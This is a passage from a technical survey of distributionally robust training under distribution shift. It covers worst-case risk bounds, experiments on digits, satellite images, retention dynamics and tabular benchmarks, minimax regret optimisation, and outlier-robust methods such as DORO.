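They also give two finite-sample bounds for losses between 0 and B. One is of order √(complexity/n)/α, where the complexity is that of the class of regressions. It gives no useful information for large neural networks. The other avoids complexity and bounds the error by

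(2/α) { √(excess squared error of μ̂) + approximation error + CB(2K log(2/γ)/n)^{1/4} }

with probability at least 1 − 3γ in each of the K folds. The excess is the amount by which μ̂'s squared error on the held-out fold exceeds that of the best regression in the class. The approximation error is the distance between that best regression and the true conditional risk.

The n^{−1/4} term holds for any number of attributes and any size of network. But the modeller cannot observe the approximation error when each Z has only one loss, because a poor regression and noisy labels can give the same squared error. A rigorous upper confidence bound therefore needs an assumption about the regression class. The estimate also tends to be too low when μ̂ is poor, because the average loss in a wrongly chosen group cannot exceed the average in the worst group. The 2024 version extends the finite-sample theory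 to unbounded losses, if large values are rare enough.

### The same calculation for treatment effects

The correction draws on *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020), which estimates the average effect of a treatment on the worst-off subpopulation. In one of its examples, the treatment lowers a harmful outcome by 0.1 on average but raises it by 0.184 in a subpopulation that makes up 90% of the study. Conditional averages are necessary here because nobody observes what would have happened to the same person without the treatment.

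Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, derives the tightest upper and lower bounds that these conditional averages allow on the CVaR of individual effects, which is the average effect among the worst-affected individuals. In a study of French job-search counselling, the bounds showed that a change with a small average benefit would harm a substantial subpopulation.

### Choosing the attributes

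The choice of Z determines which shifts the guarantee covers. Including more attributes in Z allows for more subpopulations, but may make the worst one implausible. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example in which the decision to order a test may shift while the prevalence of disease stays fixed. Once the permitted subpopulation is small enough, doctors in the worst shift test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

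Li and colleagues recommend choosing α from the size of a known group, or reporting the smallest α at which the worst-case loss stays acceptable. In data on 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest group defined by race and an age of at least 50 made up 5% of patients. They used all the patient features as Z and found that linear regression did about as well as three alternatives, even on the worst 5%. All four models had losses on the worst 5% that were up to six times their average loss.

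In their other experiment, the researchers tested whether the estimate could be used to select a model for future data. They compared four neural networks that classified satellite images by land use and had similar accuracy on images taken up to 2013. One used CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The researchers estimated the networks' worst-case losses from the earlier images, using attributes that included location, date and cloud cover, then tested the networks on images from 2016 to 2018.

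| Model | Average loss, earlier images | Average loss, later images | Loss on later images of Africa | Accuracy on later images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet, ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

The DenseNet with invariant training, a method that looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across settings, had the lowest average loss on the earlier images. The CLIP-based model had the lowest estimated worst-case loss, and it did best on the later images, especially those of Africa. This was a single choice among four models, and the CLIP-based model had very different pre-training from the others. Even its accuracy fell from 61% on the earlier images to 38% on the later images of Africa, so ranking the models well did not ensure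 that any of them was reliable there.

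## Measured performance on shifted data

Robust training minimises the largest loss over a ball of populations, but no theorem guarantees that the resulting model will beat ERM on any particular one, so the two have to be compared by experiment. Robust training mostly did better in the early experiments, which used small models and shifts that the researchers built themselves. Later benchmarks used naturally occurring shifts, such as the move from one US state to another, and robust training showed little or no advantage on them.

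### Two simulated shifts

Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with five inputs. A plane through the origin separated the two classes, but 10% of the labels were wrong. They used the hinge loss, a radius of 0.5 and orders k of 1.5, 2 and 4. They then rotated the plane by up to 180° and measured the loss on 100,000 new examples at each angle. With no rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. As the angle grew, the ranking of the methods reversed, and k = 1.5, the most robust setting, did best after large rotations.

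Most of these rotations lie outside the ball. Rotating the plane by an angle s changes the correct label for a fraction s/180° of inputs. For those inputs, the label that had 10% probability now has 90%, so its likelihood ratio is 9, while the other label's ratio is 1/9. The chi-square divergence is therefore about 3.56 · s/180°, which reaches 0.5 at 25°. The corresponding limits are 39° for k = 1.5 and less than 2° for k = 4, and the guarantee does not apply beyond them.

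The robust models may have done better at large angles only because their predictions were less confident. After a rotation of 180°, any classifier that has learned the original plane is wrong on 90% of examples. The hinge loss on those errors grows with the size of the weights, whereas a model with all its weights at zero has a loss of 1 at every angle. A model with small weights can therefore have a lower loss after a large rotation without classifying more examples correctly.

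A second simulation used a regression with 2,000 training examples, in which the coefficient on one input rose by 1 whenever that input exceeded its 95th percentile. The fully robust solution adds ½ to this coefficient everywhere. A calculation for the stated population shows that this reduces the average loss in the 5% of cases above that threshold from 1.34 under ERM to 0.55, and raises the overall average from 0.09 to 0.13.

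Duchi and Namkoong report a similar trade-off as ρ increases from 0.001 to 4.5. Their text calls the tail measure the 90th-percentile loss, but their figure caption calls it the minority's loss. Only the caption's description fits the calculation. The 90th-percentile loss would rise from about 0.1 to 0.35, because the example at that percentile belongs to the common 95%, and robust training increases that group's losses.

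### Handwritten and typed digits

"Learning models with uniform performance through distributionally robust optimisation" reports a test on real data, using the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST training set with up to 10% replaced by typed digits in various fonts. A small neural network, trained in the ordinary way, turned each image into features. A linear classifier was then fitted to these features, either by ERM or with a chi-square ball. The table gives percentage error rates on typed digits, first for ERM and then for the robust model at ρ = 50. The last column gives the smallest radius guaranteed to cover the typed digits as a subpopulation.

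| Typed share of training data | All typed digits | Digit 3 | Digit 6 | Digit 9 | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 → 16.78 | 6.69 → 6.69 | 35.63 → 38.39 | 30.12 → 25.98 | none suffices |
| 0.1% | 12.14 → 10.40 | 6.89 → 6.99 | 21.06 → 14.27 | 21.95 → 17.03 | 499.5 |
| 0.17% | 11.05 → 9.48 | 6.89 → 7.19 | 19.69 → 12.80 | 19.00 → 10.83 | 299.5 |
| 1% | 6.01 → 5.18 | 4.92 → 3.54 | 7.97 → 7.97 | 10.73 → 5.81 | 49.5 |
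| 1.67% | 5.07 → 3.82 | 4.63 → 3.54 | 6.59 → 5.91 | 9.35 → 4.13 | 29.5 |
| 10% | 2.10 → 0.61 | 2.66 → 0.69 | 1.77 → 0.39 | 3.44 → 0.59 | 4.5 |

When typed digits made up 10% of the data, robust training removed about 70% of the errors on them. The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points and stayed below 1%.

When the training data contain no typed digits, the test population has no likelihood ratio with respect to the training population, so it lies outside every ball. In this case, robust training had slightly lower error overall but higher error on the digit 6. When typed digits make up 0.1% or 0.17% of the training data, a likelihood ratio exists, but the typed digits still lie outside the ball of radius 50. Robust training helped anyway, perhaps because the typed digits resembled difficult handwritten ones that it had already given more weight.

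Including a few typed examples helped more than changing the objective. Replacing 60 of the 60,000 images with typed ones cut ERM's error from 17.35% to 12.14%, about three times the largest reduction that robust training achieved on typed digits as a whole.

### Large errors and hard classes

The next experiment involved no shift. Duchi and Namkoong predicted the rate of violent crime in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes, using absolute loss and 50 random splits into 1,800 training and 318 test communities. They compared a chi-square ball with lasso, ridge and elastic net, three standard ways of limiting the size of the coefficients. The robust models had a similar or slightly higher median loss but a much smaller maximum loss. As ρ grew to 10, the median rose slowly and the maximum fell.

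The dual formula predicts this result. The test communities come from the same population as the training ones, so the experiment shows that the improvement in the tail carries over to new examples from that population, but not how the model would perform in, say, another country or decade.

The task in the last experiment was to recognise 120 breeds of dog from 100 training images per breed. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each breed against all the others and counted a prediction as correct if the true breed was among the five highest scores. On each method's hardest breed, accuracy was 0.17 for robust training and 0.03 for ERM. Overall accuracy was 0.38 for robust training and 0.28 for ERM.

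Average accuracy also rose, which makes the improvement on the hardest breeds harder to interpret. If robust training had only traded accuracy on easy breeds for accuracy on hard ones, the average should have stayed the same or fallen. Duchi and Namkoong suggest that the robust objective also acted as a regulariser, which is plausible with 12,000 features and only 100 positive examples per classifier. If so, the hardest breeds may have improved because the classifiers overfit less.

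The robust objective may also have corrected a class imbalance. Each classifier's own breed makes up 1/120 of its training data, and a chi-square ball of radius 10 allows that share to rise to 41%. Simply giving the rare class more weight might have had much the same effect. Separating these explanations would require comparing the robust models with ERM on rebalanced data.

### When badly served users leave

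A model's errors can also cause the next shift. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a service that retrains its model on current users in every round. Let λ_k be the expected number of users in group k, R_k their expected loss, ν(R_k) the share who stay, and b_k the number of new users. The expected number in the next round is

λ_k ν(R_k) + b_k.

Suppose equal numbers of users join at −1 and +1 each round, the loss is (θ − Z)², and a share e^{−R} of each group stays, where R is the group's loss. When the groups are equal, ERM chooses θ = 0 and both have loss 1. If the group at −1 grows to a share of ½ + δ, ERM moves θ to −2δ. That group's loss falls to about 1 − 4δ and the other's rises to about 1 + 4δ, so more users leave the smaller group. Near the equilibrium, the excess share in the next round is about (3/e)δ ≈ 1.10δ, so the imbalance grows by about 10% per round.

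If the modeller uses a ball that includes an even split, robust training keeps θ at 0. Both groups then lose the same share of users and gain the same number of new ones, so the excess shrinks to δ/e ≈ 0.37δ.

For K equal groups with equal losses R and a strongly convex loss function, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that ERM is unstable if the largest eigenvalue of GH⁻¹Gᵀ exceeds

K(1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R)).

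The rows of G are the gradients of the groups' losses, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The eigenvalue is large when helping one group greatly harms another, and the threshold is low when users leave quickly. In the example, the eigenvalue is 4 and the threshold is about 3.44. With absolute loss, the ERM solution jumps to the larger group as soon as the shares differ, and no retention function can make the balance stable.

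### The radius and the stability guarantee

Hashimoto and colleagues set the chi-square radius to (1/α − 1)² to protect every group of proportion at least α. With the factor ½ used here, their radius is (1/α − 1)²/2, but a radius of (1/α − 1)/2 is the smallest that suffices. Theirs is larger because their proof uses the largest possible value of (L − 1)² for every user, although the actual value is usually much smaller for users outside the group.

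For α = 0.1, their radius is 40.5 instead of 4.5, which protects groups down to 1.2% of the population. The constant in their dual formula uses the convention with the factor ½ but keeps the original radius, so the objective as printed has a radius of 81 and protects groups down to 0.6%. The bound on each group's loss still holds, but training is much more cautious than a modeller who set α = 0.1 would expect.

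Their stability theorem gives a condition under which a group that starts above a share α_min stays above it. Let ν_max be an upper limit on the share of any group that stays, and let β be group k's share of new users, which must also exceed α_min. If the total number of users is at most Σb_k/(1 − ν_max), the group remains above α_min in the next round whenever

ν(R_k) ≥ 1 − (1 − ν_max)β/α_min.

For example, suppose a group supplies 20% of new users, α_min is 10%, and at most 90% of any group stays. The group then needs a retention rate of at least 80%. If the share of users who leave equals the error rate, the group's error rate can be at most 20%, which a worst-case risk below 20% ensures.

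The theorem does not guarantee that robust training will reach such a low risk. The task may be too hard for any model in the class, and the service has to know how its users respond to errors before it can calculate the threshold. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice. They prove the result for population quantities, so a service with few users would also have to allow for sampling error.

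### Simulated retention and a typing test

In a simulation with two equal-sized groups, one linear classifier was accurate for both, but the best classifier for either group alone was 50% accurate on the other. In each round, 1,000 new users joined each group, and existing users left in proportion to their group's error rate. Hashimoto and colleagues trained the robust model with a fixed threshold η = 0.95, the optimal value for α_min = 0.2.

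Under empirical risk minimisation (ERM), small random differences between the groups grew, and after about 300 rounds accuracy on the minority group fell sharply in most of the ten runs. The robust model kept that accuracy at about 80%. In a separate test, the robust model was 75% accurate on a minority that made up 1% of users.

"Learning models with uniform performance through distributionally robust optimisation" reports a user study of simple autocomplete models trained on 366,361 tweets with either ERM or the robust objective. Each model predicted the next word from the previous one. The share of tweets in African-American English varied from 10% to 90%. Each of 1,000 crowdworkers copied ten tweets using one of the models, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would use its suggestions in their own writing. For workers copying the African-American English tweets, the robust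 model raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would use the suggestions from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for workers copying the other tweets.

The workers used the system only once. The researchers simulated the later rounds using curves fitted to the survey answers, so the study did not observe a minority group shrinking or recovering. The study also assigned tweets to workers without regard to how the workers wrote. Their comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, so part of the improvement may have come from a mismatch between the training loss and what users wanted. The researchers consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, where the groups it implicitly protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

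### Natural shifts in tabular data

Benchmarks for distribution shift long concentrated on images and text, and *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) describes tabular ones as largely missing. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 22 methods on seven selected shifts in census and traffic data, including shifts from California to Puerto Rico, from New York City to Bogotá, and from 2010 to 2017. The robust methods included CVaR and chi-square training of neural networks, using the mini-batch algorithms from *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The main alternatives were ensembles of decision trees.

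Each method had 200 configurations, and the comparison used the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the source population. The robust methods were competitive on three of the seven shifts and did worse on the other four. The tree ensembles were competitive on six, although their accuracy fell about as much from source to target as other methods' did. They probably did well on the target because they had fitted the source better.

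Choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy on the source population tends to favour a small radius. But when Liu and colleagues chose them by performance on the worst subgroup of the source data, the results for the shift from California to Puerto Rico hardly changed. Choosing them on a sample from Puerto Rico improved the robust methods considerably, but it also improved the tree ensembles, and it requires labelled data from the target, which robust training is supposed to make unnecessary.

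The main problem was a change in the label's distribution given the inputs, which caused most of the accuracy drop in at least 80% of the 169 source–target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Marginal robust training does not cover such changes. Joint robust training does, but it trains against the change that is worst for the model, which may look nothing like the one that occurs.

In the Puerto Rico example, a tree ensemble that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 was 81.4% accurate in California and 71.8% accurate in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues found that many of the people affected worked in jobs that depend on communication. They added a column recording how well each person spoke English, and accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%. The same column made no significant difference for a shift from California to South Dakota. It helped in Puerto Rico because the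 original columns lacked data on the cause of the shift, which reweighting them could not supply.

The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended this study to eight datasets, 172 source–target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how hyperparameters were chosen affected performance more than the shape or radius of the ball did. An apparent advantage of robust training can therefore come from a better base model or more thorough tuning, unless both methods use the same model and are tuned equally.

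### Pretrained models and estimated groups

A comparison that keeps the model fixed gives a more favourable result, but for a different set of populations. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adapts TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes labelled examples and a new row as input and predicts the row's label. The method clusters the training examples within each class and minimises the largest loss over the clusters. It doesn't need true group labels for training or model selection.

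Performance here means accuracy on the worst of four groups, which are defined by combining an attribute such as sex or age with the label. Averaged over five datasets, this was 47.9% for the original TabPFN and 46.0% for XGBoost, a standard tree ensemble. Fine-tuning all of TabPFN's parameters gave 48.0% with ERM and 69.0% with the robust objective. Updating only 0.016% of the parameters, those that control how much attention the network gives to each labelled example, gave 72.6% with the robust objective.

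In a simulation, two minority groups each made up 5% of the training data. For test examples from these groups, the median share of attention on training examples from the same group was 23% before robust adaptation and 56% after.

Because the groups in the main test depend on the label, some of the gain may come from better performance on the rarer label. In one dataset, about 85% of online shopping sessions end without a purchase, so a model trained for average performance is likely to predict "no purchase" in doubtful cases. Clustering within each label gives the rarer label more influence, even if the clusters do not match any hidden group.

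The gains were also smaller on census data. Average worst-group accuracy across three US states rose from 66.8% to 71.1%. But in Massachusetts, where worst-group accuracy had been highest, it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. A second version, which built its set of populations from several subsets of the data, also lowered worst-group accuracy in Massachusetts, to 72.8%.

Kim and colleagues report that both versions had higher average worst-group accuracy than every compared method that did not use true group labels, including CVaR, chi-square and KL training. However, they took the results for these three from an earlier benchmark that did not use the same pretrained model, so the comparison does not show whether a divergence ball would have worked as well as estimated clusters on TabPFN.

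### Testing a worst-case bound

Testing a model on one target population can show that its certified ceiling on loss doesn't hold there, but it can't show that the worst-case risk is low. If the loss on the target exceeds a correctly computed ceiling, the target must lie outside the ball. If the loss is below the ceiling, the target may be inside the ball, or it may be outside but shifted in a way that does little to raise the model's loss.

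The Puerto Rico result shows how far apart the ceiling and the measured loss can be. The tree ensemble's error rate was 18.6% in California, which gives a chi-square ceiling of 58% at ρ = 0.5 and 100% at ρ = 4.5. The measured error in Puerto Rico was 28.2%. A shift with a divergence of only

(0.282 − 0.186)² / (2 · 0.186 · 0.814) ≈ 0.03

could have caused this increase. The true divergence between the two populations is at least that large and may be much larger, because it also counts changes that do not affect the model's errors. Setting the radius to the true divergence could thus produce a valid but useless ceiling.

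The digit experiment has the same gap between the ceiling and the measured error. A classifier with an overall error of 0.5% has a chi-square ceiling of 71% at ρ = 50. The robust model's measured error on typed digits was about 5% when they made up 1% of the training data. The error is low for typed digits, but this is no evidence that it would be nearly as low for the worst population in the ball.

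A better result for ERM on some target does not contradict the optimality guarantee either. A further mismatch in the benchmarks is that the robust methods minimise a worst-case version of a smooth training loss, while the tables report accuracy. The most accurate classifier already has the lowest joint worst-case error rate.

In their work on Wasserstein balls, Li and colleagues point out that most theory covers either the original population or the worst one in the ball, while practitioners measure performance on a particular target. To test a worst-case bound directly, one would compute it from held-out source data, then reweight those data towards the examples with the highest losses until the divergence reaches ρ. New examples from the reweighted population would show whether the bound holds and how tight it is. Only data from several real targets can show whether natural shifts come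 close to that population.

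## Noise, outliers and perfectly fitted training data

A model can have the lowest worst-case risk in its class and still be a poor choice, because the worst-case risk gives a high loss the same weight whether the model has neglected a group, the outcome was unpredictable, or the label is wrong. When a model fits its training data perfectly, robust training has no high losses to reweight.

### Loss that no model can avoid

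Suppose a model predicts a single number θ for everyone, with squared error as the loss. In a clean group the outcome is always 0.1, so the loss is (θ − 0.1)². In a noisy group the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected loss is (θ − 0.5)² + 0.25. Minimising the larger of the two losses gives θ = 0.5. The noisy group's loss is then 0.25, the lowest possible. The clean group's loss is 0.16, although predicting 0.1 would reduce it to zero. Moving θ to 0.3 would cut the clean group's loss to 0.04 and raise the noisy group's to only 0.29.

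Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a similar example to argue for judging a model by its regret. This is its expected loss on a population minus the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves there:

Regret_Q(θ) = E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] − min over θ′ of E_Q[ℓ(θ′; Z)].

Minimax regret optimisation (MRO) chooses the θ whose largest regret over the possible populations is smallest. In the example, subtracting each group's lowest achievable risk removes the noisy group's unavoidable risk of 0.25, and MRO chooses θ = 0.3, where both groups have regret 0.04. Marginal robust training does not subtract the noise from the conditional risk.

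Agarwal and Zhang prove their guarantee for a finite list of possible populations, whose likelihood ratios never exceed B, and for losses between 0 and 1 that are Lipschitz in the prediction. With high probability, the regret of the trained model on every listed population exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case regret by at most the order of

√(vd/n) + Bd/n.

Here v is the largest mean squared likelihood ratio on the list, and d combines the logarithms of the class's covering number and of the number of populations. Therefore, if some model is nearly the best for every population, MRO finds a model that is also nearly the best for each. The corresponding bound for robust training compares the loss on every population with the lowest achievable worst-case loss, which may be high only because one population is noisy.

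For squared error and a convex class, the error improves to order Bd/n when the smallest worst-case regret is close to zero. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case where robust training, under the same conditions, has an excess worst-case loss of order √(log n/n). Regret is easier to estimate because two good models make similar errors on the same noisy examples, so the difference between their losses varies less than the losses themselves.

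### What minimising regret costs

To compute regret, the modeller first finds the best model for each listed population, using one weighted training run per population. MRO then puts weights on the populations and alternates between training a model on the current mixture and raising each population's weight in proportion to an exponential of the model's regret there. The result is a random mixture of the models from all rounds.

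Agarwal and Zhang suggest n² rounds for n training examples, which means 100 million training runs for 10,000 examples. About n rounds are enough to match the general 1/√n rate, but that is still 10,000 runs. The work in each round also grows in proportion to the number of populations.

A divergence ball contains infinitely many populations, so the modeller cannot list them. She can instead fix a rival model θ′, maximise over populations, and then maximise over rivals. The largest regret over the ball equals the largest value, over all θ′, of the worst-case risk of ℓ(θ; Z) − ℓ(θ′; Z). The dual formula gives this worst-case risk for any one rival, but she still has to search over all of them.

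Minimising worst-case regret may produce the same model as ERM. When θ estimates a mean under squared error, its regret on Q is the squared distance from θ to the mean of Q. In a small enough chi-square ball around P, the mean of Q can be equally far above or below the mean of P. The θ with the smallest worst-case regret is therefore the mean of P, which ERM also chooses.

MRO can also make a worse choice than robust training, as in this example from Agarwal and Zhang with two populations and three models.

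| Model | Loss on population 1 | Loss on population 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

MRO selects model 2, although model 3 is almost as good on population 1 and much better on population 2. Robust training selects model 3. The regrets on population 1 are high only because model 1 is perfect there, and model 1 fails completely on population 2.

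*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) raises the related objection that minimising the largest regret may protect less against the worst scenario than ignoring uncertainty altogether, because it gives up improvements in bad scenarios for larger gains in good ones. But the paper also describes a problem in which the worst-case cost is infinite and the worst-case regret is finite, so the decisions can be ranked only by regret.

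*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) shows when the choice of objective matters for linear regression under shifts of size ε in Wasserstein distance. As ε tends to 0, DRO and many simpler methods achieve the best possible rate of regret. At a fixed ε, DRO still achieves it under a condition on the problem's effective dimension, but in other cases its regret is too large by a factor that grows with the dimension. MRO always achieves the best rate, and the paper reduces it to a convex problem, which avoids the repeated training runs. A penalty on the spectral norm also achieves this rate.

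Minimising regret can help even a modeller who cares only about worst-case loss. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) simulates data from several sources and compresses it to a few dimensions, minimising either the largest regret or the largest error. When the sources had different amounts of noise, minimising the largest regret gave roughly the solution for noiseless data. Minimising the largest error did not, and its worst-case reconstruction error was higher.

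### Why the best classifier does not change

Under 0–1 loss, the most accurate classifier also has the lowest worst-case error rate. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove the stronger result that the worst-case error rate rises strictly with the ordinary error rate until the worst-case rate reaches 1, so the two objectives rank all classifiers below that point identically. This holds for both the training sample and the population.

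The proof needs only the ordinary error rate p. The smallest shift that raises it to q reweights all errors equally and all correct predictions equally, so its divergence is

D(q, p) = p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and the worst-case error rate is the largest q for which D(q, p) ≤ ρ.

Take another classifier with a higher error rate p′, and suppose q is below 1. If q is at most p′, the second classifier clearly has the higher worst-case error rate, since any positive radius allows some increase. Otherwise p′ lies between p and q, so p′ = (1 − s)p + sq for some s between 0 and 1. The divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, and D(q, q) = 0, so

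D(q, p′) ≤ (1 − s)D(q, p) ≤ (1 − s)ρ < ρ.

Raising the second classifier's error rate to q therefore uses only part of the radius, and a slightly larger shift takes it above q.

The objective cannot rank classifiers whose worst-case error rates have reached 1. At a chi-square radius of 4.5, for example, a classifier that errs on 10% of examples and one that errs on half of them both have a worst-case error rate of 1.

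The theorem also means that a modeller who tunes hyperparameters by the worst-case error rate on held-out examples will choose the ones with the best ordinary accuracy, even if she thinks she is selecting for robustness.

### Surrogate losses

In practice, classifier training minimises a smooth surrogate, such as the logistic loss, whose values differ between examples. Robust training can then give a different classifier from ERM, but Hu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to using a steeper loss.

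At the robust solution, each example's weight is a non-decreasing function w(ℓ) of its loss. Since w(ℓ)∇ℓ is the gradient of H(ℓ), where H is the integral of w, the robust solution is also a stationary point of ERM with the loss H(ℓ) in place of ℓ. For chi-square, H is proportional to (ℓ − η)_+², the squared excess of the loss over a threshold η. For KL divergence, H is proportional to e^{ℓ/λ}, where λ is the multiplier on the divergence constraint. At λ = 1, this turns the logistic loss log(1 + e^{−m}), where m is the margin, into 1 + e^{−m}, which is the exponential loss plus a constant. Robust training with the logistic loss is then ERM with the exponential loss, which is well known to be sensitive to outliers.

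A steeper loss does not necessarily make the classifier more accurate on shifted populations. Hu and colleagues prove that if the class contains every possible function, robust training with common surrogate losses has a solution that predicts the most likely label under P for each input. ERM has the same solution. With a restricted class the two methods can differ, but there is no general reason to expect a lower error rate from the robust classifier after a shift.

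### Structured shifts and random predictions

The equivalence depends on the ball's freedom to put extra weight on any error. Hu and colleagues remove that freedom by dividing the data into categories and allowing only the categories' shares to change. The classifiers A (12% error everywhere) and B (5% in a 90% majority, 50% in the minority) from the discussion of marginal training show the effect. At a chi-square radius of 0.5, the worst-case error rates are:

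| Permitted shifts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Any reweighting of examples | 44% | 39% |
| Changes in the two groups' shares | 12% | 23% |

If only the groups' shares can change, A becomes the better choice. For a small enough radius, the worst-case error rate then exceeds the average by an amount proportional to the standard deviation of the error rate between groups. A classifier can reduce this standard deviation without changing its average error.

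Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets and allowed the class shares to change. Unrestricted robust training had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM on all eight. Structured training had a lower worst-case error rate over the changes in class shares it was designed for than ERM did on seven. On census data, it lowered this rate from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%.

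The theorem also does not cover random predictions. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) note in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that a deterministic classifier with error rate p has a CVaR of min(1, p/α), so one with 90% accuracy has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. They then suppose there are five such classifiers, at least four of which are right on any given example. If one of the five is picked at random for each prediction, no example has an expected loss above 0.2, and the CVaR falls to 0.2 while average accuracy stays at 90%.

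In this example a majority vote would do better, because it would classify every example correctly. A random choice is more useful when the classifiers disagree too much for a vote to work. Zhai and colleagues find suitable classifiers by boosting, in which each new classifier is trained with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The low CVaR applies only to expected losses over the random choice. If the system chose one classifier at random and used it for everyone, the worst tenth of examples would again have a loss of 1.

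### Mislabelled examples and outliers

Recording errors tend to have high losses, so robust training gives them more weight. Suppose 99% of observations are 0 and the other 1% are recorded as 10 by mistake. Under squared error, ERM estimates the mean as 0.1. With the chi-square ball of radius 4.5, the mistakes can receive up to 31% of the weight, and the robust estimate is 3.1. With CVaR at α = 0.1, they can receive up to 10%, and the estimate is 1.

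*DORO* tested whether outliers caused the poor results of robust training on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset. The researchers trained a small neural network by ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. CVaR and chi-square training, which had been unstable and less accurate than ERM, became accurate and stable on the remaining data. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels then made ERM only slightly worse, but made both robust methods much worse.

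The flipped labels are the stronger evidence, because removing the examples with the highest losses also removes people whose outcomes are correct but hard to predict. Their removal makes the task easier for any method that concentrates on high losses.

DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, ignores the highest losses and applies the robust objective to the rest. It assumes that a share ε of the training population is contaminated:

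P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃,

where P̃ can be any distribution. The DORO risk is the smallest worst-case risk among all distributions P′ that could be the clean part of P_train. In each mini-batch, the algorithm sorts the losses, drops the highest share ε, and takes a gradient step on the dual objective for the remaining examples. In the example with recording errors, the DORO risk at ε = 0.01 is lowest at θ = 0, the correct value.

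But the same rule can discard a real minority. In the two-group example, setting ε = 0.1 removes every user in the 10% minority when θ = −1. The DORO risk is then 0, so the method selects the model that fits only the majority. DORO can therefore protect a hidden group only if the group is larger than the share of data the modeller is willing to discard.

### What DORO guarantees

The theory bounds the excess worst-case risk on the clean population. If the loss has a finite moment of order 2m, whose 2m-th root is σ, the excess is at most of the order of

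σε^{1 − 1/(2m)} for CVaR and σε^{1/2 − 1/(2m)} for chi-square,

where the chi-square result requires m > 1. No method can improve these rates. With a finite fourth moment (m = 2), the chi-square bound shrinks like ε^{1/4}, so halving it requires 16 times less contamination. For CVaR, about 2.5 times less is enough. The chi-square ball is more vulnerable because it can magnify very rare losses by a much larger factor.

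Another theorem bounds the expected loss of the worst group, if every group makes up at least a proportion α of the clean population. The bound is the larger of three times the DORO version of CVaR and

(3σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² is now a limit on the mean squared loss of every model. With α = 0.1 and 1% contamination, this second term is about 3σ. For error rates, where σ can be as high as 1, a bound of 3 gives no information. The contamination would have to be about 0.01% for the term to fall to 0.3.

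The researchers also ran DORO on CelebA, which has 162,770 training images of faces, and on CivilComments, which has 269,038 online comments. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on the worst group.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
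| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on the ordinary robust method in all six comparisons, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of them. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy across epochs fell from 21 to 17 points, but that was still about twice ERM's.

These results depended on knowing the groups. The researchers chose the hyperparameters and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, and found no satisfactory way to choose them without those labels. The amount of data to discard must also be chosen carefully. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.005 when α was 0.2. The smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data, so discarding slightly more could have removed as many examples as the group contained.

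### Other ways to handle bad labels

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* criticises DORO because nobody has shown that its algorithm comes close to minimising the DORO risk. The paper also criticises earlier Wasserstein methods that ignore a small share of the probability. Their objective becomes a form of CVaR as their radius falls to 0, so they remain sensitive to outliers even without a shift.

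Its own method handles the two problems separately. For linear predictors with a convex Lipschitz loss, the worst-case loss over shifts of the inputs within a Wasserstein-1 ball is

E_P[ℓ] + ρζ‖w‖,

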